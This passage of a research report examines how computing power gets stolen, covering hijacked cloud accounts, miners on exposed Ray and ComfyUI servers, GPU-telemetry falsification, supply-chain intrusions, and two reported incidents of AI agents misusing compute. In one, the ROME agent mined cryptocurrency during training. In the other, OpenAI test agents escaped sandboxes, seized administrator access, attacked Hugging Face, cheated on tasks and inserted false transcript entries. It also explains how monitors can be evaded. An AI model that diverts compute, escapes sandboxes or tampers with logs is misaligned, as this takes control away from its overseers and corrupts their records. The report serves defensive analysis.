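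Google Cloud suggests that customers label the projects that do heavy computing, so that staff can distinguish legitimate work from mining. Labelling helps staff catch a miner in the accounts department's project, but it could make a diversion of computing power inside a labelled project harder to notice, because staff expect heavy use there.

Other alerts detect mining itself. Microsoft regards any connection from a customer's machine to a mining pool as a strong sign of compromise, and GuardDuty also checks for connections to known mining addresses. Someone who diverted the same machines to train a model would not need to contact a mining pool, so one of the three warning signs in the AWS campaign would be absent. An insider could also avoid the other two, the unusual login and the unfamiliar requests.

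Cloud providers can warn customers when charges pass a set budget, whatever the machines are doing. But a large customer has to set that budget high enough to allow for normal variation, which can hide theft. Suppose a company spends $1 million a day and asks for a warning at 20% above that. A thief who uses $150,000 of computing a day will not trigger it. At $3 an accelerator-hour, that is 50,000 accelerator-hours a day, enough to match the Solar Open total in about 13 days. Theft is even harder to detect from costs when a company owns its machines, since a stolen hour on an idle accelerator adds little beyond electricity.

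Cloud companies share responsibility for security with their customers. The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer protects its passwords, sets each user's permissions and updates the programs it installs. AWS says the November 2025 campaign fell within the customers' responsibilities. This is accurate, since the intruders logged in with valid credentials, but it also lets AWS describe a successful attack on its customers without admitting any failure of its own.

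Subscribers to the premium version of Google's security service can recover some of the charges for mining that the service failed to detect, provided they followed Google's advice on detection. This gives Google a financial reason to improve its detection. But the programme covers mining on rented virtual machines, and it apparently would not reimburse a customer whose machines were hijacked to train a model.

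### Stolen access to hosted models

A thief can also use an AI company's accelerators without controlling them. Companies that host models let customers' programs send requests over the internet. Each request includes a key, a long password that identifies the customer, so anyone who has the key can use the model at that customer's expense.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, lost such a key in March 2026. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine that held the key. The machine's login check failed without warning, which left the machine open to the internet for several days. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of access to publicly available models, or almost $29,000 a day. That is twice what Parks took per day from his two cloud providers combined.

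The thief does not seem to have hidden the use, which was large enough to notice. But METR regularly runs large tests that use a lot of model time, and its staff were used to error messages that often meant nothing. Its internal dashboard also did not show everyone when requests were hitting the model company's limits. The company had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

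METR discovered the theft when it realised that the extra use did not come from any of its tests. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can, and now monitors the keys for unusual use.

In another case, the model company noticed first. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an intrusion at Comet, whose Opik platform helps developers test and monitor AI applications. An intruder obtained 29 keys, and a model company alerted Comet to unusual activity. A model company can see all the requests made with a key and compare them with those of other customers. But it doesn't know which tests a customer has planned, which METR needed to know to identify the theft.

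A thief cannot use a key of this kind to train a model from scratch. The thief sends text and gets text back, while the company's software runs the model on the company's machines. The thief cannot load a new model onto those machines, see gradients or change the parameters. Spending more on requests does not help, because every request runs the same finished model.

METR's key was for inference, but some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples. A key with permission to do this would let a thief do some training, but only on models and with methods the company offers, and the company would normally keep the resulting model on its own servers.

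A thief could still use stolen access to help train a model elsewhere. The thief could collect a strong model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation, but would need separate accelerators for the training. The $600,000 is also difficult to convert into accelerator-hours, because the price of a request covers the cost of developing the model as well as running it.

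### Fast thefts and quiet ones

Most of the miners in these reports worked fast, and few tried hard to avoid notice. Microsoft explains that miners have to start machines very quickly to make an attack profitable, since the victim may lock them out at any time. Five machines held for four weeks would earn a miner as much as 280 held for 12 hours and would be much less conspicuous, but the miner would have to keep access to the account for the whole four weeks. A miner who expects to lose the account soon therefore has good reason to start as many machines as possible at once.

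These reports are therefore better evidence of how quickly intruders can seize machines than of how long they can keep them. The times they give are mostly for the start of an attack: 22 seconds, ten minutes and three hours. None gives a typical dwell time for miners. The AWS campaign was still active a month after it began, but intruders can keep a campaign going for months by moving to new accounts, even if each victim stops the mining within a day.

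Intruders who steal data can stay much longer. Google Cloud describes a group with links to Chinese state hackers that went undetected for at least 18 months while collecting source code, and an Iran-linked group that kept its access to a victim for over two years and took nearly a terabyte of data. These cases show that a skilled intruder can remain inside an organisation for longer than a training run would take. Because neither group had to start hundreds of machines, they don't show that anyone could use a large number of accelerators there for that long without discovery.

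The thief in the METR case came closest to combining heavy use with long access. The use went unnoticed for three weeks because it looked much like METR's own work. A company that trains AI models would have the same difficulty noticing an unauthorised training run.

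## What security researchers found on hijacked AI servers

Cloud providers mostly see a hijacked account's logins, requests and charges, while security researchers who find a hijacked server can often see what the intruders ran on it. Since 2023, researchers have found cryptocurrency miners on many servers that companies had set up for AI work, some of which were already joined into clusters. An intruder on such a cluster is in much the same position as an insider at an AI company, because the machines are already running and their owner expects them to be busy.

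### Two waves of attacks on Ray clusters

Ray is free software for running AI work on many machines at once. A programmer submits a job, such as training a model, and Ray divides it among the machines of a cluster. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* reports that Anyscale, which maintains Ray, counts Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

In the versions that Oligo studied, Ray accepted jobs without a password. Anyscale designed it for closed networks and warns users not to open it to the internet. Some users did so, often without realising it, which let strangers run any program on their clusters. When security researchers reported the missing password check as a flaw in 2023, Anyscale replied that it was a feature. Many scanning tools skip disputed flaws, so owners who checked their systems may have had no warning.

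In March 2024, Oligo Security, which sells software that protects running applications, reported the first wave of attacks. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates that wave from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists victims in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals. Oligo found hundreds of hijacked clusters, and most of their machines had GPUs. Most of the clusters already contained miners or programs that gave the intruders remote control.

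Oligo reported that some machines had been compromised for "at least 7 months". The oldest trace it found is a remote connection that an intruder opened on 5 September 2023, slightly less than seven months before the announcement. The first miner it noticed dates only from 21 February 2024. These dates are good evidence that an intruder can keep access to an AI cluster for about seven months, but weaker evidence that one can use it heavily for that long.

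The second wave came to light in November 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, attribute it to different attackers and think it may have been active since September 2024. The attackers distributed their software through the code-sharing site GitLab until it removed their account on 5 November. Five days later they were using GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they were back within two hours.

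The largest hijacked cluster that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe had more than 1,000 machines, and about 60% of the cluster was running at full load. They put its list price at $3 million to $4 million a year. For 1,000 machines, that is 34 to 46 cents an hour each. They price a single A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of the machines can't have had a GPU of that class. Even $4 million a year would rent only about 150 A100s at $3 an hour, fewer than a third of the number of GPUs in Lablup's cluster.

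The intruders could take more than computing power. On one server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a 240-gigabyte archive containing a company's source code, models and datasets. A thief who wanted to train a model there would already have had much of the necessary material.

Much of Oligo's evidence came from the clusters' own control pages, which were open to anyone. These pages listed the jobs the intruders had submitted and the error messages they had received. An owner who read the list could have found the intruders without any special equipment. The intruders may therefore have kept their access for a long time because nobody looked, rather than because they were very good at hiding.

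### Exposed servers and hijacked servers

Lumelsky and Elbaz count "over 200,000" Ray servers exposed to the internet in one passage and "more than 230,000" in another. Their data comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Exposure means only that a stranger can reach the server, and some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract and study attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that "a portion" of the total was vulnerable or already hijacked, but give no number. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back*, an advisory on the same campaign, nevertheless describes over 200,000 servers as compromised.

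The growth in the count is also uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz call it a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier number at about 20,000, but they also say Oligo originally saw only a few thousand. Some of the increase may be new decoys, because the publicity in 2024 gave security companies a reason to set them up.

Counts of other exposed AI systems are much lower. After removing decoys, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found just over 1,000 servers running ComfyUI, an image-generation program. Lava, another security company, found just over 2,000 servers whose GPU readings anyone on the internet could see. These counts cover different software, so they can't confirm or refute Oligo's figure, but Censys's count shows that removing decoys is feasible and worth doing.

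Oligo's estimate that attackers might have taken almost $1 billion worth of computing power in the first wave also needs care. Oligo quoted AWS prices of up to $858,480 a year for one GPU machine. At that price, $1 billion would pay for about 1,160 machines for a year. Hundreds of clusters could contain that many, but probably few of the machines were the most expensive kind. One that Oligo showed had A6000s, which are workstation cards.

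The thieves' earnings provide a rough check. TeamTNT earned just under two cents per dollar of stolen capacity. At that rate, stealing $1 billion of capacity a year would earn nearly $20 million. The attackers Oligo traced ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in one pool for Zephyr, a minor coin. That rank suggests a smaller operation, but it isn't conclusive because they also used other pools.

Even if the $1 billion figure were right, the accelerators would have been scattered across 300 clusters. If each of the 1,160 machines had eight accelerators, there would have been about 9,300 in all, or an average of about 31 per cluster. That is enough for a small experiment but far too few to train a frontier model.

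### Many small machines

The ComfyUI attacks show that mining can work on even more scattered hardware. Hobbyists and small studios often run ComfyUI on a single machine with a powerful GPU, and many rent that machine from a cloud provider. According to Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026), an attacker searched for open ComfyUI servers, installed miners on them and used them to relay other people's internet traffic. Censys discovered the campaign in March 2026 because the attacker had left a file server open to the public.

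The files included the results of one scan, which covered about 6,400 addresses from a list of 105,210. The tool found 624 working ComfyUI servers, of which 214 were vulnerable, and hijacked 97. It repeated such scans every three to four hours.

Some of those 97 may have been decoys. If the rest of the list had been similar, the attacker would have found about 10,000 working servers, ten times as many as Censys counted after removing decoys. The attacker may have scanned the most promising addresses first, but Censys notes that the attacker's records contained many decoys.

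If all 97 were real and had one accelerator each, they would supply 2,328 accelerator-hours a day running continuously and match the Solar Open total in about nine months. But they would be close to useless for ordinary large-scale training because they had no fast network between them. The machines in the big Ray cluster already worked together, but most of them lacked accelerators suited to training.

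A later version of the attacker's software also reserved the GPU for the miner, so other programs could not use it. An owner who tried to generate an image would probably have failed and might have looked for the cause, so the attacker apparently preferred mining more coins immediately to keeping access to the server for longer.

### Miners that falsified GPU readings

Some miners have tried much harder to stay hidden. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw a machine with A100s using 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's control page showed the GPU as 0% busy. They concluded that a hidden miner was running. The readings alone are weak evidence, because a loaded AI model waiting for a request also occupies memory without doing work.

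The evidence is better for SANSAR, a set of mining tools that security researchers at the software company Elastic described in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026), criminals installed it in late October after getting in through an exposed Ray service. It could mine on both processors and GPUs. While it mined, ordinary monitoring tools showed the GPUs as 0% busy, with made-up temperature and power readings. SANSAR also hid its programs and files and could resume after a restart.

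Elastic's researchers examined the tools directly, rather than inferring the deception from odd readings. Their findings show that working software for falsifying GPU telemetry exists and that criminals have used it on a server set up for Ray, but provide little evidence of how common such software is.

Falsified readings would be at least as useful to someone training a model, who, unlike a miner, can't profit from brief access. However, only the machine's own readings are falsified, and the owner of a cluster can check other sources.

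### Why a hijacked machine cannot vouch for itself

A GPU reading passes through several layers before anyone sees it. Sensors and counters on the chip produce the raw numbers. The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip, reads them. A library (a shared set of routines) supplies them to monitoring programs, and a collector sends them to a central display. An intruder with full control of the machine can alter any of the software layers, and every program above that layer will then receive false numbers.

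SANSAR altered the library. More monitoring programs on the same machine would not necessarily have helped, because they commonly get their numbers from that library too. If a company runs three such programs and all three show an idle GPU, it still has only one independent reading.

Security software has a similar weakness. It usually gets its list of running programs from the operating system, and an intruder who controls the operating system can remove entries from that list. A defender can place checks in deeper layers, but an intruder may reach those as well. A machine's records therefore can't prove that it is clean, though they can still be useful after a break-in because intruders make mistakes and rarely falsify everything.

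This kind of deception normally requires administrator rights. On a well-run shared cluster, an ordinary user can submit jobs but can't change the monitoring software. An employee with only a user's account would therefore have to make an unauthorised training run look like approved work. A system administrator, or an AI agent with the same rights, could also falsify the readings. Giving fewer people and programs administrator rights protects the telemetry as well as the machines.

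Readings taken outside the machine, such as the power it draws or its traffic through a network switch, don't depend on its operating system, but they aren't automatically safe. Many servers contain a small separate computer, called a management controller, that lets an administrator switch the server on or reinstall its software. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reports that Lava found 36,872 controllers reachable from the internet. An intruder who takes over a controller has a way into the server beneath its operating system. An owner who wants an independent reading therefore needs to check who else can reach the device that produces it.

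### Monitoring that outsiders could crash

An intruder can also stop the monitoring. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw that Lava found in a common Nvidia monitoring tool. The tool collects each GPU's load, memory use, temperature and power for a central system to read. On about a quarter of the exposed servers that Lava found, outsiders could also reach a diagnostic feature and, without logging in, overload it to crash the tool.

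Nvidia published a security bulletin about a weakness in GPU monitoring on 28 July 2026, and the details became widely known in October. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), a public record of the flaw, listed no known exploitation on the day of the bulletin, so the case does not show that a thief ever used it.

In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs on exposed servers belonging to nearly 300 organisations. They included Nvidia's B300, H200 and H100 chips, which are built for large AI workloads. The organisations had an average of about 40 exposed GPUs each, far fewer than a frontier cluster contains, though a few may have had many more. The published readings showed which chips each server had and how busy they were, which would help a thief choose a target.

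Crashing a monitor is a cruder way to hide than falsifying its readings, because a central system can raise an alarm when a machine stops reporting. But people may ignore the alarm if the monitor often fails for innocent reasons, as METR's experience with error messages suggests.

### Intrusions through trusted software

Leading AI companies may be more careful than the owners of the exposed Ray servers, and an internet scan can't reach a cluster on a closed network. But almost every company installs software written by others. In a supply-chain intrusion, the attacker tampers with software or a service that the victims already trust, and the victims install the malicious code themselves.

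In December 2024, attackers put a Monero miner into several releases of Ultralytics, a Python package for recognising objects in images. The first was available for roughly half a day, and users noticed that something was wrong. A replacement meant to be safe also contained the miner. The package had a very large number of users, but only those who installed a bad release in the short time it was available were at risk.

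Malicious code that steals passwords can be harder to notice than a miner, because it needs hardly any computing power. It can also give attackers much more access. Google Cloud describes a break-in that began on 24 August 2025, when attackers added such code to Nx, a tool for building software. At the victim company, an employee's editor installed the malicious version in an update. Within 72 hours, an intruder had used the stolen credentials to gain full administrator rights over the company's AWS account by going through its build system, which automatically tests new code and puts it into use.

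The victim noticed the intruder three days after the initial break-in and quickly removed them. By then the intruder had copied data, shut down machines and made the company's private code public. An intruder with the same permissions could have started machines for mining or training, within the account's service quotas. Someone who wanted only the computing power would have had no reason to destroy anything, and might have gone unnoticed for longer. Google Cloud describes only one victim, so we can't infer from this case how long such intrusions usually last.

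Attackers reached far more potential victims through LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway. A gateway passes requests from a company's staff and programs to the models they use, and it often holds the keys for several model companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM ran Trivy in a system that also held the passwords for publishing new releases.

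The company FutureSearch discovered the attack after a mistake in the malicious code crashed its machine. It was the first to report the attack to PyPI, the public library that distributes Python packages, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Without that mistake, the code might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the discovery at 11:48 and the block on downloads at 13:38, almost three hours after the first release. The longer time fits the other evidence better, because a 40-minute window would have closed before FutureSearch discovered the attack.

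The difference affects estimates of the attack's reach. Kummarikuntla's *AI Gateway Attack* reports that LiteLLM has roughly 3.4 million downloads a day. At an even rate, that is about 95,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 420,000 in three hours. Both numbers are upper limits, because many downloads would have been of older, safe versions, and one company's automated systems may download the same package thousands of times.

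LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers compromised it again on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM (2026) reports that this time its own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, which LiteLLM withdrew the same day. The signature did not protect users because it correctly showed that the package came from LiteLLM's release system.

In these cases, people discovered the malicious packages within hours or days. Those who had installed one could still be at risk afterward, because a stolen password works until its owner changes it. An attacker's dwell time inside a victim's systems can therefore be much longer than the time it takes to discover the package.

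### Miners on AI gateways

Attackers have also broken into gateways directly. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM gateways and other exposed AI systems, whose results included credential theft and cryptocurrency mining. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports similar attacks on decoys. Decoys provide good evidence of what attackers attempt, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, but they can't show how long a real owner would take to notice an attack.

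*When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, from the security company Darktrace, describes a real victim. On 12 June 2026, a customer's AWS server, which ran LiteLLM and had access to Amazon's hosted models, downloaded a miner and began contacting a mining pool minutes later. Darktrace had no logs from inside the server but could see its network traffic, so it saw the theft almost from the start. Its staff alerted the customer, and someone later shut the server down.

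Darktrace suspected that the intruder had guessed a password, but could not confirm it and found no evidence that a flaw in LiteLLM was involved. Wiz's findings suggest that the intruder may have used such a flaw. Attackers used one to install a miner on Wiz's decoys, and that miner came from the same internet address as the miner on the customer's server. The same group may have attacked both, though two groups could also have used the same download server.

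The case shows that an observer can catch a miner without trusting the machine it runs on. Because the traffic was encrypted and looked ordinary by itself, the observer had to recognize its destination as a known mining pool and know that the server had not behaved that way before. A training run on a company's own cluster might send nothing outside the building for such an observer to see.

A single gateway provides little computing capacity. It is valuable mainly for its keys, which could give a thief the same kind of access to finished models that METR's thief had. The day after the mining began, someone tried and failed to use Amazon's hosted models through another of the customer's accounts. Darktrace could not establish that the two events were connected.

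### The absence of a stolen training run

None of these reports describes an intruder controlling a frontier-scale cluster or using hijacked machines to train a model. Large training runs use more than 10,000 accelerators, while the biggest cluster in Oligo's account had, on a generous reading, the same list price as about 150 A100s. Oligo found that intruders on some Ray clusters could have interfered with a victim's training, which is different from starting their own training run.

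Researchers would have recognised a miner more easily than a stolen training run. They looked for known mining programs, connections to mining pools and the attackers' accounts at those pools. Ray is built to run AI jobs, so an unauthorised training job on a Ray cluster could look like the owner's work to anyone who didn't know the owner's plans. These reports describe no such case, but that is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be if the researchers had been able to check each job against a list of approved ones.

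There are also reasons to think such runs were rare on these machines. Criminals who want money can earn coins immediately by mining, whereas profiting from a new model takes data, expertise and a buyer. Those who want a model may be able to copy one instead of training it, as the intruders on some of the Ray clusters could have done.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw rival groups on the same exposed clusters shut down each other's miners, and sometimes the owner's work. Some of the groups' software stopped any unfamiliar program that used a lot of processing power. A thief's training run that needed the cluster for weeks would have been an obvious target, and the thief would have had to keep other groups out without alerting the owner.

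## Incidents in which AI agents used computers without permission

Unlike the intruders on the Ray clusters, who had to break in, an AI agent in training is already on its owner's machines and has permission to run programs there. Two AI developers have described incidents in which such agents used computers in ways nobody had authorised, including one in which the agent mined cryptocurrency.

### Mining during the training of ROME

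*Let It Flow* (2025), by the Alibaba-affiliated ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describes how the team built ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work. The team trained ROME partly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempted tasks by typing commands and running code inside a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the programs in it can reach. The team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

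Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from a team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first assumed it had an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

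The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs of those episodes showed that the agent had started the relevant steps itself. It had used GPUs assigned to training for mining and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The agent had not been instructed to do either, and its tasks did not require them.

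Matching times in this way can provide strong evidence. Suppose an agent runs code on a certain server 10% of the time. If an outside intruder were causing alerts there at random moments, the chance that one alert occurred while the agent was running code would be one in ten, but the chance that six all did would be one in a million. The comparison only works server by server, because with tens of thousands of sandboxes, some agent is always running code somewhere. The account of the incident doesn't include the number of alerts the team matched.

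The paper reports that the mining diverted computing power from training and raised costs, but not how many GPUs the agent used, for how long, or how much cryptocurrency it mined. The mining may have started before the first alert, so it is also unknown how long it went undetected.

The team notes that the first warning came from the firewall rather than the training curves. Its description of reinforcement learning suggests why. Most of the model's attempts at a task finish quickly but a few drag on, which leaves many GPUs underused until the last attempts end. Mining in those gaps would barely slow the training. The team's software also switches GPUs between making attempts and updating the model, so changing GPU load is normal in its system.

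If the agent had trained a model on the same GPUs instead of mining cryptocurrency, it might not have produced the mining traffic, but the attempts to reach the internal network might still have exposed it.

### What the paper says about motive

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* calls the mining a "side hustle" and adds that cryptocurrency offers agents a way into the economy. The ROME paper doesn't report that the agent wanted money or freedom. It describes the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which is also an interpretation. An instrumental step helps to achieve some other goal, and the paper doesn't explain how mining would have helped ROME finish a task or earn a higher score.

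The mining may have a more mundane explanation. ROME may have repeated something it learned from its training data, for which its developers drew on about a million public code repositories. Or it may have installed other people's software that contained a hidden miner, as users of the Ultralytics package did in December 2024. In that case, the logs would still show the agent starting the program that led to the mining.

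Knowing where the coins went would help to distinguish these explanations. Mining software normally needs an account or wallet to credit. A known criminal's wallet would point to a hidden miner, while one the agent had created would suggest something closer to Axios's version. The account of the incident doesn't mention a wallet. Axios asked Alibaba and the research team for comment and got no immediate response.

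### OpenAI's research machines in July 2026

The second incident is much better documented, but it involved no reported mining. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Agents in these tests escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also gained access to parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

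Two groups of agents used computers without permission on 19 July, in separate test runs. One took full control of the machine beneath its sandbox and could move from there to connected systems. The other regained administrator access to a server that supplied software packages, then gained administrator rights over a group of cloud machines. An administrator of such machines can normally start and stop programs on any of them, which is most of what someone would need to divert their computing capacity.

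| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents control one of the cloud machines |
| 16:35 | Agents start a program of their own with high privileges |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the test runs |

The agents apparently ran only a little work of their own on the cloud machines. In the first hours of 20 July, staff shut down six sets of programs that agents had started and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. One of the programs gave the agents access to the contents of another machine's disk. OpenAI describes no mining or model training by the agents. It doesn't say that the cloud machines had accelerators, and the one machine it identifies was hosting the package server. The incident is therefore evidence that agents can gain an administrator's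 powers over research machines, but it gives little indication of how many accelerators they could have seized.

The alert was about unusual requests to OpenAI's identity system from accounts associated with the package server. A software account usually does the same few things every day, so unusual activity is easier to spot there than in a researcher's account. The agents gained control of the cloud machines after this alert, so the dwell time for that control was zero by the usual definition. Staff still took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and most of the events in the table happened during that time.

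The agents had other access for longer. On 13 July, six days before the alert, they stole the means to create administrator credentials for the package server. In an earlier episode, they had administrator control of the server for nearly nine days, from 26 June until staff took it offline on 5 July. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network. Staff traced the scanning to a test run and saw that agents were using the server to pass messages and reach other systems, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Staff investigated again only after the agents' heavy use had made the server unavailable.

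In June, the tool detected the behaviour, but people misjudged it. Scanning a network is roughly what people expect from a model being tested on its hacking skills. METR's staff made a similar mistake while a thief was using their stolen key, because they normally used models heavily.

The agents also diverted computing power in a less obvious way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent ran on OpenAI's accelerators. The company had authorised the test but not the attack, so the inference used for the attack was diverted. Neither investigation gives the amount in accelerator-hours. A check of which jobs were running would have missed the diversion, because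 it would have shown an approved test on the machines assigned to it.

The break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside the scope of METR's investigation. Public information about that part of the incident comes from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the model that had driven most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company strengthened its sandboxes, reduced accounts' permanent privileges and began monitoring much more of its agents' activity and reasoning. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes offline environments for training and testing the company's strongest models.

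OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research inference and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company later included the system among the safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, released on 18 November 2026. A faster switch would have saved little time in July unless someone had decided sooner to use it. A rule that OpenAI announced in August may matter more. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

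Control Room covers inference, including models' attempts during reinforcement learning. It could stop an agent that was misusing accelerators, but halting the agent's output would not necessarily end a separate training program that the agent had already started.

Any central switch also depends on a complete list of what is running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved, but someone later found another version, which OpenAI shut down on 29 July. OpenAI had missed this version even though it had made the model itself and was looking for it. The version was in light use, so it may have used few accelerators, and a large training run would presumably have been harder to overlook.

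### How an authorised agent differs from an intruder

Hijacking a cloud account leaves signs at each stage: a login from an unfamiliar location, then new machines, then a bill. ROME was already running on the training servers and used GPUs already assigned to the project, so the login and the job were genuine.

Such misuse shows up mainly as lost work. Suppose an agent takes 2% of the capacity of a 1,000-accelerator job for 30 days. The agent gains 14,400 accelerator-hours, and if the job slows by the same 2%, the job finishes about 15 hours late. Large training jobs often lose that much time to faults. If the company owns the machines, its electricity bill may barely change, because the accelerators would have been busy anyway.

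It can also be harder to tell who did what. Many workloads in OpenAI's tests shared a login for the package server, so the account name alone could not identify the agent. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads in early July. A company can give each agent its own identity, much as it does with employees, but may need to do so for tens of thousands of agents that each exist for a few hours.

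Agents' short episodes make it harder for them to train a model. An employee can work on the same project for months, but when an agent's episode ends, the next agent may know nothing about the project. OpenAI's agents partly overcame this by leaving messages and tools for others. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. A series of agents might therefore continue a project that none of them could finish alone, though a training run lasting weeks would take much more coordination than reusing a stolen credential.

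A computer's owner has some advantages against an AI agent that are missing against a human insider. Developers commonly record every command an agent gives and much of its written reasoning, while no employer has a comparable record of a dishonest employee's thoughts. The ROME team used such records to solve its case. METR obtained about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, and in many of them agents acknowledged that they were acting outside their task. A company can also stop every copy of a model at once.

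Like the GPU readings that the miners falsified, these records are useful only if the program under suspicion can't alter them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries that agents had inserted, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its monitors and automated graders. Both findings can be true if those logs were separate from the transcripts that METR read, but METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

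Many of the detection methods from earlier cases still work when an agent exceeds its permissions, as OpenAI's agents did. Those agents needed new credentials and administrator accounts, and one of the steps they took to gain more access set off the alarm. An agent that stays within its permissions but uses its GPUs for the wrong work, as ROME did, doesn't produce those signs. To detect this, the owner has to check what the job is computing, or at least whether its output accounts for the accelerator-hours it used.

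### How far two incidents can support a general claim

The ROME case probably shows that an agent can divert accelerators without being asked to, though the evidence is the developers' own account, which does not establish how deliberate the mining was. OpenAI's incident involved a different company and different models, and its records are much fuller, so it is hard to dismiss unauthorised use of machines as a peculiarity of one team's training.

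We can't tell from either case how common the behaviour is. We don't know how many of ROME's episodes involved mining, or how many comparable episodes at other companies involved none. But even a very low rate could matter. If one episode in 100,000 led to mining, a test of 1,000 episodes would have a 99% chance of showing nothing, while a training run of a million episodes would produce about ten cases.

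The conditions at OpenAI were also unusual. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it had trained the main model to be highly persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to OpenAI, the instructions and software that customers use can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would behave this way. It is more relevant to research clusters, where companies train and test unfinished models and keep many of their accelerators.

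OpenAI has better evidence than the ROME team about why its agents misbehaved. The agents were trying to pass the test by cheating. In training, models had received rewards after using parts of a system they were not supposed to touch, and this behaviour became more frequent during one of the main model's training runs. An agent might also seek extra computing power if that would help it pass a task, but this is an extrapolation, since the agents in July mostly sought information and access.

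Together, the two incidents do not show that agents can seize a cluster and train on it. ROME used accelerators for mining, but nobody has published the scale. OpenAI's agents gained wide powers over some machines but ran only small programs on them. Neither account describes an agent assembling a large block of accelerators, keeping it for weeks or training a model of its own.

Both incidents were also discovered through activity that a covert training run might not need. ROME's network traffic triggered a firewall alert, and OpenAI's agents were trying to extend their access. An agent that quietly misused the accelerators it already had would have been less likely to be discovered in either way.

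## What a training run needs that mining does not

Whether the thieves, intruders and AI agents in these cases could have trained a model depends on how much arithmetic their machines could do and whether the machines could work together.

### Turning stolen money into FLOP

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies two ways to estimate this total. One starts from the hardware:

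C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute delivered in FLOP, N is the number of accelerators, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the job achieves. The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find the corrections takes about four more, for a total of about six. The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, so they need less computation than a dense model of the same size.

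The European Commission calculates that training a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Training an image generator used 200,000 A100 GPU-hours, which it puts at about 10^23 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation.

The hardware formula can also turn a sum of stolen money into FLOP. Parks took about $3.5 million of cloud capacity. At $3.50 an hour, the middle of the range that Lumelsky and Elbaz gave for an A100, that would buy one million accelerator-hours. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of it:

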